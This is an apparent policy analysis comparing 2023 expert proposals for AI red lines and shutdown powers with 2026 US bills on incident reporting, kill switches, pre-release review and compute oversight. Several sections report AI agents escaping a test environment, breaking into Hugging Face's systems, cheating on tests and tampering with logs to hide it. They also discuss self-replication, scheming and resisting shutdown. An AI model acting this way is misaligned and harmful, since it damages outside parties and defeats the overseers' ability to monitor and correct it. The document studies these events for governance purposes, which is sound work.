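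If a model copied itself to an outside server and then did nothing, it would still have crossed Russell's red line. Bengio's rule might have stopped the model before release if a test had shown that it could copy itself. Nobody would have a claim under a liability law, because nobody would have suffered a loss.

### What two bills would do

S. 2938, the U.S. Senate bill that would make developers submit frontier models to government tests, mentions self-replication once. Its plan for permanent federal oversight must include an analysis of test results, covering "self-replication capabilities", weaponisation potential, scheming and the automation of AI development. The bill has no clause specifically on breaking into computers, and the closest it comes is a reference to threats against critical infrastructure.

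Its main concept is the "adverse AI incident", which includes two kinds of dangerous behaviour. A "loss-of-control scenario" is one in which an AI system does any of the following:

- behaves contrary to its instructions or programming
- deviates from rules that its designers or operators have set
- changes its operating rules or safety constraints without authorisation
- operates beyond the scope that people intended
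- pursues goals other than the intended ones
- subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms
- behaves unpredictably in some other way that is harmful to humanity

"Scheming behavior" means deceiving designers or operators, for instance by hiding true capabilities and objectives. Attempts also count as incidents. These definitions set no minimum level of damage and would cover most of what worried Russell, but the bill uses them only for measurement. The Energy Department would collect data on how likely each system is to cause such incidents, and recommend ways to contain them. The tests have no pass mark, so a developer would not break any rule even if its model schemed in every test.

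The FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House of Representatives bill that would license auditors, has its own list of model behaviours. The list covers helping with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons, conducting a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, evading control by the developer or user, and unsupervised conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. But a risk of such behaviour is a "catastrophic risk" only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to property. Those figures come from state laws. An unsupervised cyberattack that could injure 40 people and do $900 million of damage would fall outside the definition, and a fall in the victim's share price would not count towards the $1 billion.

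The bill's list of "critical safety incidents" goes further and includes any loss of control of a frontier model, however little damage it causes, though the bill's definitions do not explain the term. The list also includes unauthorised copying of a model's weights to systems outside the developer's control. That clause seems aimed at thieves, but its wording would also cover a model that sent its own weights to an outside computer, which is the most worrying form of self-replication. A third entry covers a model that deceives its developer to defeat monitoring, if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and did not arise in a test designed to elicit it.

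A developer would have to report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department, in confidence, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had occurred. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency. Failing to report could cost the developer up to $1 million a day. These clauses set no penalty for the incident itself, so neither bill makes it unlawful for an AI system to copy itself or break into a computer.

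### Tests that reached real systems

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and data, announced that a swarm of AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had broken into part of its systems. Five days later, OpenAI reported that the agents were its own and had escaped a test environment that was supposed to be isolated, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

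Chris Painter, president of the AI evaluation organisation METR, described the incident to a Senate subcommittee, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents to evaluate their cybersecurity skills. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the intrusion. The agents had found ways to cheat on the tests and spent days trying to conceal this, partly by interfering with logs. Painter called the attack on Hugging Face "just an offshoot" of that larger effort.

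Other companies, including Anthropic, Meta and Google, faced similar questions about their own models. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) noted that AI firms' models had hacked government websites, among other systems. The hearing documented the Hugging Face case best, and that case shows how differently the rules would work.

The agents plainly violated Russell's proposed ban on breaking into other systems. It is less clear whether they replicated themselves, because OpenAI launched the 10,000 copies. Russell's proposed penalty, withdrawal from the market, does not fit a model that is still being tested. But he described his list as requirements that systems must satisfy "in order to be deployed", so the intrusion should at least have stopped OpenAI from releasing the same model until it had fixed the problem. A rule that applied only to products on sale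 would not cover the testing period, when this harm occurred.

Under S. 2938 the event would be an adverse AI incident on several grounds, since the agents went beyond the scope that people had set for them and tried to defeat oversight. OpenAI would have had to take part in the Energy Department's testing programme and give the department any information it requested. But the bill does not require developers to report incidents unasked. Its ban on deployment would not apply either, because to "deploy" a system means to give access to it outside the developer's custody. More testing would not have fully solved the problem, because the agents escaped from a test. A government that required dangerous-capability tests would also need rules for containing them, and the containment protocols in S. 2938 are only recommendations.

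The FRONTIER Act covers models that a company is using internally, so it would have required a report, most likely for loss of control. The deadline would have depended on when OpenAI first had reason to suspect its own agents. If that was 16 July, the report was due on 19 July, two days before the public statement. If it was 18 July or later, the statement came within the time limit. The Under Secretary could also have ordered a very large developer to undergo a new assessment by a licensed auditor. The reporting clauses do not require a developer to notify a company its agents have attacked. An emergency order halting work on the model would have required a finding of imminent catastrophic risk, and accounts of the hearing mention no deaths, injuries or billion-dollar losses.

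Existing criminal law already forbids people from breaking into computer systems. The main federal law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) examined whether it covers AI agents. Under Justice Department policy, prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. No one at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the department's cybersecurity unit, said he would not rely on the act as it now stands to bring a charge. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer specialising in AI governance, disagreed, arguing that after several incidents a company can no longer claim it did not know what its models might do.

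Kajunju's argument shows that a company knew of a risk in general, but the department's policy concerns what the defendant knew about a particular intrusion. That is harder to prove when the agents acted without instructions and hid some of what they did. Bailey's reading therefore looks safer for a first offence, though Kajunju's argument gets stronger with each further offence.

A civil lawsuit could impose Russell's second red line on one company before Congress does. On 29 September, a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. Liu reported that the group is seeking no damages. It wants an injunction barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

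### The September 2026 hearing

The day after the group sued, Hawley chaired a hearing on "rogue" AI agents in a subcommittee of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. He and Blumenthal had already cited the intrusions when pressing congressional leaders for a vote on S. 2938. They wrote in a letter that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). House Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled that the House would not act on AI before a recess lasting until after the November elections.

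Painter and Hobbhahn testified with Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security firm Dragos, Daniel Kokotajlo of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, and Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor and the only university academic among them. Altman declined an invitation, which OpenAI said it had received only the previous Friday.

Painter and Gaudette described different problems. Painter's agents attacked a company though no human had asked them to. Gaudette's example, as Liu reported, was a human intruder who, with an AI system's help, tried and failed to break into the network of a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. Criminal law already applies to the intruder. The FRONTIER Act's clause on unsupervised cyberattacks would probably not cover that case, because a person was in charge. Russell's rule would cover both cases, since it would treat any AI system that breaks into computers as unacceptable,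 whether or not a person told it to.

Hobbhahn asked that independent researchers have employee-level access throughout development and that developers keep models' written reasoning readable. Kokotajlo wanted companies to disclose incident logs and how much of their computing power they devote to controlling AI. These proposals would help officials find out that a model had replicated itself or broken into another system, but none of them would prohibit either act.

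Senators disagreed more about China than about the facts. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, argued that China would not pause if the United States did, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, saw the same competitive danger. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China, which restricts the internet so tightly, would let rogue agents operate freely. His reply is a good one for this rule, because a ban on unauthorised break-ins puts a country at little disadvantage in a race unless avoiding them requires it to hold back its best models.

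Hawley himself favored liability, saying "if you break it, you pay for it". He and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, had announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) described the bill as already introduced, while Roll Call and LaCasse described it as planned.

The most detailed account of its terms comes from a Chinese-language news report by 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to create two kinds of criminal and civil liability:

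- Operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause hacking damage or loss.
- Developers would be liable if they knew or should have known that their agent was capable of hacking, and had failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

This would address the problem of intent, because a prosecutor could examine the company's precautions instead of having to find an employee who wanted the break-in. How much easier a case would become depends on the final wording. "Should have known" is a test of carelessness, but Roll Call reported that the bill would make firms liable for "reckless design", which usually means that a firm knew of a risk and ignored it. Every leading developer has known of the risk of such break-ins since the summer's disclosures.

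The Hawley-Murphy proposal comes closer to a red line on hacking than S. 2938 or the FRONTIER Act does, and Murphy said that executives could face prison. Russell, however, would remove a system that crossed that line no matter how careful its developer had been. The Hawley-Murphy proposal would punish only developers without reasonable safeguards, and their models could stay on sale.

Ohm went further on liability. He urged Congress to impose strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, when AI agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. He also suggested letting private victims of AI cyberattacks sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Strict liability would avoid disputes over whether precautions were adequate, but it would apply only if one of the listed harms occurred, so an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face might not trigger it.

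Based on these bills, a ban on breaking into computers counts as "sponsored in weaker form", because the FRONTIER Act would require developers to report a loss of control. A ban on self-replication counts as "turned into a study", because self-replication is mentioned by name only in the plan that S. 2938 would require.

### Objections to red lines

Critics could fairly call these terms vague. Russell did not define self-replication, and software routinely copies itself. An agent that starts ten helpers running the same model, on its owner's computers and at its owner's request, has literally replicated. The definition of loss of control in S. 2938 is even broader. It covers behavior contrary to instructions, which includes a chatbot exceeding a word limit. That breadth does little harm in a bill that gathers statistics, but a criminal law with the same wording would cover every developer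 and might be too vague for a court to enforce.

A legislator could solve much of this by forbidding a system to place a working copy of itself on any computer whose owner has not agreed to it. That rule would exclude the ten helpers but cover the case Bengio feared. Breaking into computers is easier to define because the law already has a concept of unauthorised access, and an intrusion leaves traces on the victim's machines as well as the developer's. Scheming is much harder to prove because it depends on what a system was concealing. At the September hearing, Hobbhahn said that researchers had already seen one OpenAI model reason in language that people could not fully understand.

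Security professionals have a different worry. They increasingly use AI to break into systems with the owners' consent, and a flat ban would stop them, so here too the rule has to depend on permission. The Justice Department already has a policy against prosecuting good-faith security research, which Bailey helped develop, according to Johnson. But an exemption for testing must not cover everything that happens during a test. OpenAI had authorised the July exercise, but Hugging Face had not authorised access to its computers. The FRONTIER Act's exemption for deception in a test is narrow enough to preserve that distinction, because it applies only when the test was designed to elicit the deception.

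The hardest problem is a useful system that fails very rarely. Suppose that a model performs 100 million tasks a day and breaks into an outside computer in one task out of every 10 million. It will commit about ten intrusions a day. Yet a tester who runs a million trials has roughly a 90 per cent chance of seeing none:

(1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.90

The tester would need about 30 million trials without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below one in 10 million. A developer could therefore test in good faith, release the model and have to withdraw it on the first day.

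Russell would probably accept that result, because he wanted the threat of withdrawal to push companies towards AI that they can predict and control. But the rule, applied to his whole list, would have taken ChatGPT off the market in 2023. By his own account, it had already defamed real people, and training had made bad answers less common but had not eliminated them.

The case for zero tolerance is much stronger for self-replication, and for the break-ins that make it possible, than for defamation, though Russell proposed immediate withdrawal of the system for all three. A company can correct a false statement about a mayor, and a court can award damages for it, so the law could tolerate a low rate of failure while requiring the developer to reduce it. But it may be impossible to retrieve a copy of an AI system once it has spread to computers nobody can identify.

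## Recall, shutdown and the power to block a release

Russell proposed two rules for stopping AI systems that cross a red line. One was a recall rule that would take any system that behaved unacceptably off the market immediately and possibly fine its provider.

The other rule was a "termination obligation". A provider would have to build in a "demonstrably effective mechanism" for stopping the system, any copies of it and any other active software it had created. The provider would also have to use the mechanism upon detecting certain conditions, such as self-replication. Russell took the idea from guidelines that the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, had drawn up in 2018.

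Russell did not specify, for either rule, who would decide that a violation had occurred, what proof they would need, or how a provider could get a repaired system back on sale. Members of Congress had to settle these questions when they took up shutdown powers in 2026, after AI agents began breaking into real companies' systems.

### Five powers over a dangerous product

Politicians and journalists often call any power to stop an AI system a "kill switch". The term covers at least five different things.

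| Power | When it applies | Effect | Example from another industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | After release | The maker must take the product off the market | Contaminated baby formula leaves the shelves |
| Block on release | Before release | The product never reaches the market | The FDA refuses to approve a medicine |
| Corrective order | After an official finds a fault | The maker must repair the fault, often while sales continue | A health inspector gives a restaurant a week to replace a refrigerator |
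| Emergency stop | During an emergency | Use ends at once, and any argument comes later | Aviation regulators ground a type of airliner after a crash |
| Built-in off switch | From the design stage onwards | Someone is able to stop the product quickly | A factory press has a stop button |

The off switch is a technical mechanism, while the other four are legal powers. An emergency order that the developer can't carry out achieves little, as does a working switch that nobody has a duty to use. Russell therefore wanted providers both to build the mechanism and to use it.

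### What a recall can reach

American regulators usually have to hear from a company before they can force a recall. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can order a carmaker to recall vehicles with a safety defect, but only after the company has had a chance to argue its case. The Consumer Product Safety Commission must offer a hearing before it orders a recall of a household product, and it generally goes to court if it needs to stop sales sooner. For most medicines, the FDA can withdraw approval but can only ask the maker to recall what it has already sold. Companies carry out most recalls without an order, partly because they know the regulator could take further action or an injured customer could sue.

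Russell's rule is harsher than these ordinary powers because the withdrawal would be immediate. It would also work differently on AI because most people use the leading models over the internet, on computers that the developer owns or rents. The developer can therefore withdraw a model everywhere within minutes, while many car owners never respond to a recall notice. But everyone using the model would lose it at once, whereas owners can often keep driving a recalled car until it is repaired.

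A developer that has made a model's weights public can delete its own copy and ask other websites to delete theirs, but it cannot delete the copies that people have already downloaded. It also cannot trace those people the way a carmaker traces owners through registration records, because nobody registers downloads.

As a remedy, Russell suggested that computer hardware could refuse to run any program without a cryptographic signature from an authorised producer, much as many internet browsers already check the software they load. In principle, cancelling a program's signature would then recall every copy. The scheme would work only on machines with the check, and Russell expected the change to require a great deal from governments, industry and users.

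### The Lieu-Moran kill switch bill

The most complete shutdown proposal is the U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) noted that the introduction came days after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. However, the bill's text is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, so the disclosure did not prompt the bill, though it may have helped it.

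The bill would cover AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power at current cloud prices. Because the threshold is set in dollars rather than operations, developers could use more computing power before reaching it as prices fall. If the price of an hour on an AI chip fell from $2 to $1, the limit would rise from 50 million chip-hours to 100 million. The company must also offer the system to others through an online service or something similar, and must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A new company that had trained a very powerful model but had not sold anything would therefore be exempt.

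Covered companies would need the technical means to do four things:

- stop the system from running
- end users' access to it
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use
- shut the system down altogether

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take any of these steps after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The Secretary would act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need their agreement. Any one of the following would count as an incident:

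- the system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- it conceals a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its safety restrictions or getting unauthorised access to its own weights
- it does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage

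Only the last of these requires any damage, so the bill comes close to Russell's idea of forbidding a behaviour whatever its consequences. Breaking into a stranger's computer would usually count as pursuing an unintended goal. A model that copied itself without permission would normally need access to its own weights, which the bill also covers. But a model that defamed someone or explained how to make a weapon would trigger an order only if the results were disastrous.

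The department could fine a company up to $2 million a day for failing to maintain the required controls and up to $20 million a day for disobeying an order. At the higher rate, a company with $500 million in annual revenue would owe a full year's revenue after 25 days. The department could impose either fine only after giving the company notice and an opportunity for a hearing.

The bill has two serious gaps. The first is that its definition of an incident excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test when they attacked Hugging Face. The government could argue that the test ended when they escaped, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. OpenAI could reply that the bill covers companies for technology they make available to others, and that one of the models involved was unreleased.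 The Secretary would have to revise the definitions of covered companies and technology every year and might close this second loophole, but the definition of an incident would stay as Congress wrote it.

The second gap concerns open-weight models. A developer that only publishes files for download does not clearly provide a "hosted service" or anything like one. The Secretary would have to consider how companies release their weights when revising the definitions, but no revision could let a company switch off a file on someone else's computer. In *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu based the case for urgency on "advanced closed-weight models", where a switch can work.

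Lieu became chair of the House Democratic caucus in November. He wants the bill passed in the lame-duck session, before the new Congress takes over, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). If the bill expires with this Congress, he could reintroduce it as a leader of the majority party.

### Review and blocking before release

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would create an AI Safety Board whose reviewers would have access to a model 45 days before its release. On 29 September 2026, Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that a single objection can block. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected, according to Warner's office (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Two days later,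 Warner promised to keep pushing the bill, though he expected Congress to be away until after the November elections.

Because the attempt was not a vote, one objection doesn't show how the other senators would have voted. Reviewers with 45 days of access to a model may find a dangerous fault and persuade the developer to fix it, but they can stop the release only if the law also lets someone refuse it.

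An earlier Warner bill, S. 5061, would require developers to give the National Security Agency a model's weights at least 21 days before the model goes on sale, according to PolicyRisk's summary, *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). A developer that failed to comply would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available, or at least $36.5 million over a full year. A leading company could afford that minimum, so the bill would deter early release only if the government set a much higher fine.

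Cruz himself was negotiating a stronger proposal, a bill for the most advanced models, with John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed the terms Reuters had learned from Senate aides and others close to the talks. Developers would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

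A duty of care sets a standard for how developers behave, and a court usually decides whether a developer met it after something has gone wrong. A power to block a release applies before the public has the model, but someone has to decide what "unsafe" means. The negotiators disagreed about this, and they had not settled who would run the safety tests or how much power the government should have. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models.

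*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week. As of 14 September, the negotiators had still not published a text. Earlier bills also proposed limits on release. S. 5616, a Senate bill that has now expired, would have prohibited developers from deploying risky models. S. 2938, still pending, would bar developers from deploying advanced AI unless they complied with its evaluation programme, but a bad result would not stop a release.

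### Corrective orders and emergency stops

In November 2026, Lori Trahan proposed changes to the FRONTIER Act, her bill with Obernolte to license auditors of AI companies. One change would add corrective orders, which require a developer to repair a fault. The July version of the bill allows emergency orders only when a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Its auditors could report a weakness well before that point, but their report wouldn't oblige anyone to fix it, whereas a corrective order could.

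A corrective order is also milder than a recall. Suppose an auditor finds that a model will help with a cyberattack if a user phrases the request in a certain way. A corrective order might give the developer two weeks to fix the flaw while millions of people kept using the model. Russell's rule would take the model off the market before the repair. The milder order makes sense for faults that a developer can contain, but it would be a poor response to a model that was copying itself, because the copies might spread out of reach within two weeks.

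Representatives Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, have included an emergency stop authority in their outline for a SAFE AI Act. Support from both parties gives the idea some standing, but the strength of the power would depend on what counts as an emergency, how long an order lasts and who can overturn it. Until the outline becomes a bill, it is only a sign of interest, like the frameworks of 2023 and 2024. A separate bill with the same name, which the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) announced in July, deals with sexual abuse material and intimate images made with AI, not the shutdown of dangerous models.

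### The accord of 29 September

On the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill, President Donald Trump and AI executives signed a voluntary accord. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk of Tesla and SpaceX, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta appeared with Trump after the White House meeting. Speaker Mike Johnson also appeared and promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

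The accord followed another voluntary scheme, set up by August under Trump's Executive Order 14409, that let developers submit frontier models for government review before release. The government can start voluntary schemes without waiting for 60 senators to agree, and companies may share information more freely when they don't expect a fine. But a company that breaks a voluntary promise to withdraw a model violates no law, and it is most likely to go back on that promise when keeping it would cost the most money.

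A coalition led by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) had made this argument to Senate leaders two weeks before the signing. Its members ranged from Consumer Reports to the conservative Institute for Family Studies. They welcomed companies' recent promises of transparency as progress, but wrote that such promises "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They wanted the government to set binding standards and require independent audits. Russell had objected to the White House commitments of July 2023 for much the same reason.

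### How close the proposals come to Russell's

No proposal before Congress contains everything Russell asked for. H.R. 9917 comes closest, and its strongest part is a binding duty to build an off switch. The duty applies to every covered system, not only those that have already misbehaved, and violating it carries a large fine.

The bill is weaker on ensuring that the shutdown mechanism works. Russell wanted providers to be able to demonstrate its effectiveness. H.R. 9917 would require companies to "maintain a technical capability", and government inspectors would verify a shutdown only after a company reported that it had carried out an order. The bill doesn't require a rehearsal, though the department could add one through its rules. Without a rehearsal, the mechanism might not be tested until a real shutdown was ordered, which would matter most for a system that resists being turned off.

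The bill's duty to use the switch is also weaker than Russell's. Under his rule, a provider that detected self-replication would itself have to stop the system. Under H.R. 9917, the provider would have 15 days to report the incident and could leave the system running unless the Secretary ordered otherwise. The bill tells the Secretary only to consider requiring companies to prepare a graduated response, from slowing a system down to shutting it off. It also does not mention copies or other software that the system has created, which Russell's rule expressly covers.

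Under H.R. 9917, the Secretary "may" order a model off the market but can choose a lighter measure, such as suspending a single account. Russell would have made withdrawal automatic. On the scale of outcomes, recall is therefore "sponsored in weaker form", as is the duty to use an off switch. The duty to build the switch is "sponsored intact".

The blocking power under discussion in the Senate talks would satisfy a different part of Russell's testimony. It would let the government keep a model that broke into computers during a test from going on sale. But the government would carry the burden of proof, which Russell wanted to place on the developer. The voluntary accord meets none of his conditions, because he wanted requirements that companies could not refuse.

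### Error, lost services and misuse

In June 2026, the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The workaround allowed the model to find software vulnerabilities and demonstrate how to exploit them. The controls barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. As Roll Call reported, the department lifted the controls later that month and the models returned.

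An order aimed at some users had led to a shutdown for all users. H.R. 9917 might have led to a narrower response, because it would require companies to be able to suspend a particular pattern of use, such as requests to exploit software flaws. The bill might also not have allowed an order at all, because its list of incidents covers what a system does on its own and includes a person getting around a safeguard only if great damage follows. But the bill would not repeal the Commerce Department's existing powers, so officials who could not meet its conditions might still use export controls.

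Frazier (2026), writing with Lisa Klaassen in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who can order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it is justified. H.R. 9917 clearly gives the authority to order one to the Secretary of Homeland Security. For what can be shut off, it offers a range of measures and requires the chosen one to be proportionate to the incident.

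The bill's answer to the third question is much less satisfactory. The Secretary must determine that an incident "has occurred", but the bill sets no standard of proof. Some incidents, such as a system concealing an intention, are very hard to prove. A broad trigger with a low standard of proof could justify an order against almost any advanced model, since most will at some point do something their developers did not intend.

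Due process, the right to a fair hearing before the government takes something away, is weakest in the first week after an order. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The Secretary would then have five days to answer, and an unanswered request would count as refused. The order would remain in force throughout, so a company that used all its time might wait a week to learn that it had lost. It would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order.

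The case for acting before a hearing is that a system spreading to other computers would keep spreading while lawyers prepared. That justifies only a short order, but H.R. 9917 sets no expiry date. Congress could make each order lapse after, say, two weeks unless a judge extended it. The department could still act quickly but would have to produce its evidence soon afterwards.

The bill requires a company under an order to preserve the model's weights, so that the model can return if the government was wrong. A dangerous model could be stolen if its weights are kept, but deleting them would destroy evidence about what had happened.

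Suddenly withdrawing a model could itself cause harm if hospitals or power companies depended on it. H.R. 9917 requires the Secretary to consider backup systems, earlier versions of the model and the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules. It also requires companies to warn users of an order as far as practicable. But the test for the emergency order itself is whether it fits "the nature and immediacy" of the incident, not how much damage the shutdown would cause. A power to block a release largely avoids this problem because nobody yet relies on an unreleased model. However, blocking a release can also lead to deaths if it delays a useful medical or security tool.

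Officials might also misuse a shutdown power, for example to punish a company that had criticised the president or to favour a competitor. In Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), five Democratic senators were already demanding answers about the administration's unpredictable treatment of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI and its opaque standards for judging national security risks. The Senate negotiators would rely on the courts to prevent abuse. H.R. 9917 adds a requirement to report every order to Congress, but sets no deadline. The bill also exempts companies' nonpublic submissions from freedom-of-information requests, which protects trade secrets but could leave the public unable to judge whether an order was justified.

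## Oversight of computing power and the move to export controls

A government can recall an AI system only after it has been built. Oversight of computing power would begin earlier, while the developer is running thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to train the model. Congress has done little with this idea inside the United States. It has worked much harder on controlling who in other countries may buy American AI chips, and three chip bills were close to becoming law in early December 2026. At first glance, these export controls may seem to have grown out of the idea of overseeing computing power.

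### What Bengio and Russell wanted officials to know

Besides having developers register models above a compute threshold, Bengio suggested that the government monitor large computing capabilities and possibly restrict them. Monitoring would extend oversight beyond the developers to the owners of the machines. These are often different companies, since many developers rent chips from cloud providers.

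Bengio also proposed that officials track the size and scope of training datasets, to help them tell general-purpose systems from highly specialised ones. Officials cannot do that by counting operations, because a very large weather model and a chatbot might need the same number.

Russell was more certain about registering hardware than about registering training runs. The government would learn from a hardware register where the capacity to build a frontier model is, and from a register of training runs who is about to use it.

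### Why compute is easier to watch than algorithms or data

Algorithms and data, Bengio's other two sources of an AI system's power, are hard to police because anyone who learns of a better algorithm can use it, and a dataset can exist in many places at once. Chips are easier to oversee. Each is a physical object in one place that does a limited amount of work per second, so officials can count chips and estimate how much computing they can do.

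As Russell pointed out, the supply of chips is also concentrated. American companies design the leading ones, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) adds that American, Japanese and Dutch companies control production of the machines that chip factories need. To trace the chips, a government could start by asking a few sellers. Large clusters are hard to hide as well, because 25,000 AI chips and their cooling use about as much electricity as a town of 25,000 homes.

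Compute also has the advantage of timing, since a developer knows the size of a training run before there is a model to test.

### How chips and days add up to 10^26 operations

The size of a training run depends on three quantities:

operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds

Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip at the time of the 2023 hearings, can perform about 10^15 operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose that each one averages 40 per cent of that speed, or 4 × 10^14. A developer with 25,000 chips then gets

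25,000 × (4 × 10^14) = 10^19 operations per second.

At 10^19 operations per second, reaching 10^26 operations takes 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. With 100,000 chips it takes 29 days. If each chip costs $2 an hour to rent, either run costs about $139 million.

By the same arithmetic, the AI Kill Switch Act's threshold of $100 million worth of computing power is close to the 10^26 threshold today. At $2 an hour, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 operations, and at $1 an hour it buys 1.4 × 10^26.

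### What better algorithms do to a threshold

A legal threshold based on training compute may miss capable models as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations now will take 1.25 × 10^25 in three years, and a law with a threshold of 10^26 will no longer cover a new model that has it. The threshold may also miss a small model trained on the answers of a large one, or a finished model that is allowed to calculate for longer on each problem.

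How serious this is depends on the threshold's purpose. If legislators want to monitor the most advanced models, the threshold should rise over time, because the leading developers use more compute every year and an old threshold would cover many ordinary models. If they want to monitor a particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, the threshold should fall as models need less compute to provide that help. A single threshold can't serve both purposes for long. Bengio avoided the problem in 2023 by not specifying an amount.

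### The reporting duty of 2023 and its end

On 30 October 2023, three months after the two scientists testified, President Joe Biden adopted something close to both their proposals through Executive Order 14110, without a vote in Congress. The order directed the Commerce Department to require two kinds of report.

Under the order, companies using more than 10^26 operations to train a model would report their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Setting a separate threshold for a particular danger partly addressed the problem of relying on a single number.

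The other report concerned hardware. Anyone who acquired or owned a computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 chips like the one in the calculation above, had to disclose its location and total computing power. A site with 25,000 chips would have been below this threshold, but a developer that used it for four months to train a model using more than 10^26 operations would still have had to report the model.

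The first duty resembles Bengio's registration proposal but goes further by requiring test results. The second resembles Russell's proposal to register hardware. These similarities don't show that the testimony caused the order, since similar proposals were already circulating. Bengio's testimony linked to an article that the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, had published two weeks earlier in favour of a national registry for large AI models.

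The order's legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from industry for national defence. The Commerce Department began asking companies for reports in early 2024. In September it proposed a permanent rule requiring companies to report every quarter if they had passed a threshold or planned to within six months. The department expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies.

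The department never finalized the rule. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as part of a wider policy change. The revocation ended the duty to report.

### Compute in the bills

Later bills kept the figure of 10^26 but dropped much of what companies had to report. S. 5616, the expired Senate bill on reviewing models before release, would also have required large data centres to report their owner and location. This amounts to registering hardware, at least for the largest facilities, so Russell's hardware proposal counts as "sponsored intact" on the scale of outcomes.

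S. 2938, Hawley and Blumenthal's bill for government testing, counts as a developer anyone who takes "steps to initiate a training run" of an advanced system. The duty to take part in testing could therefore begin before a model exists. The bill does not require anyone to register hardware.

Its plan for permanent oversight is more ambitious and must outline proposals for "automated and continuous monitoring" of AI hardware use, computing resources and cloud computing. That goes beyond a register, which records what an owner declares, and could mean that private data centres constantly send data to the government. The proposals must rest on observed relationships between compute and what AI systems can do, so officials would have to examine how well compute works as a means of regulating AI before recommending it. They must also account for improvements in algorithmic efficiency. Because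 all of this is advice to a later Congress, Bengio's proposal to monitor computing capacity counts as "turned into a study", apart from the limited reporting by data centres in S. 5616.

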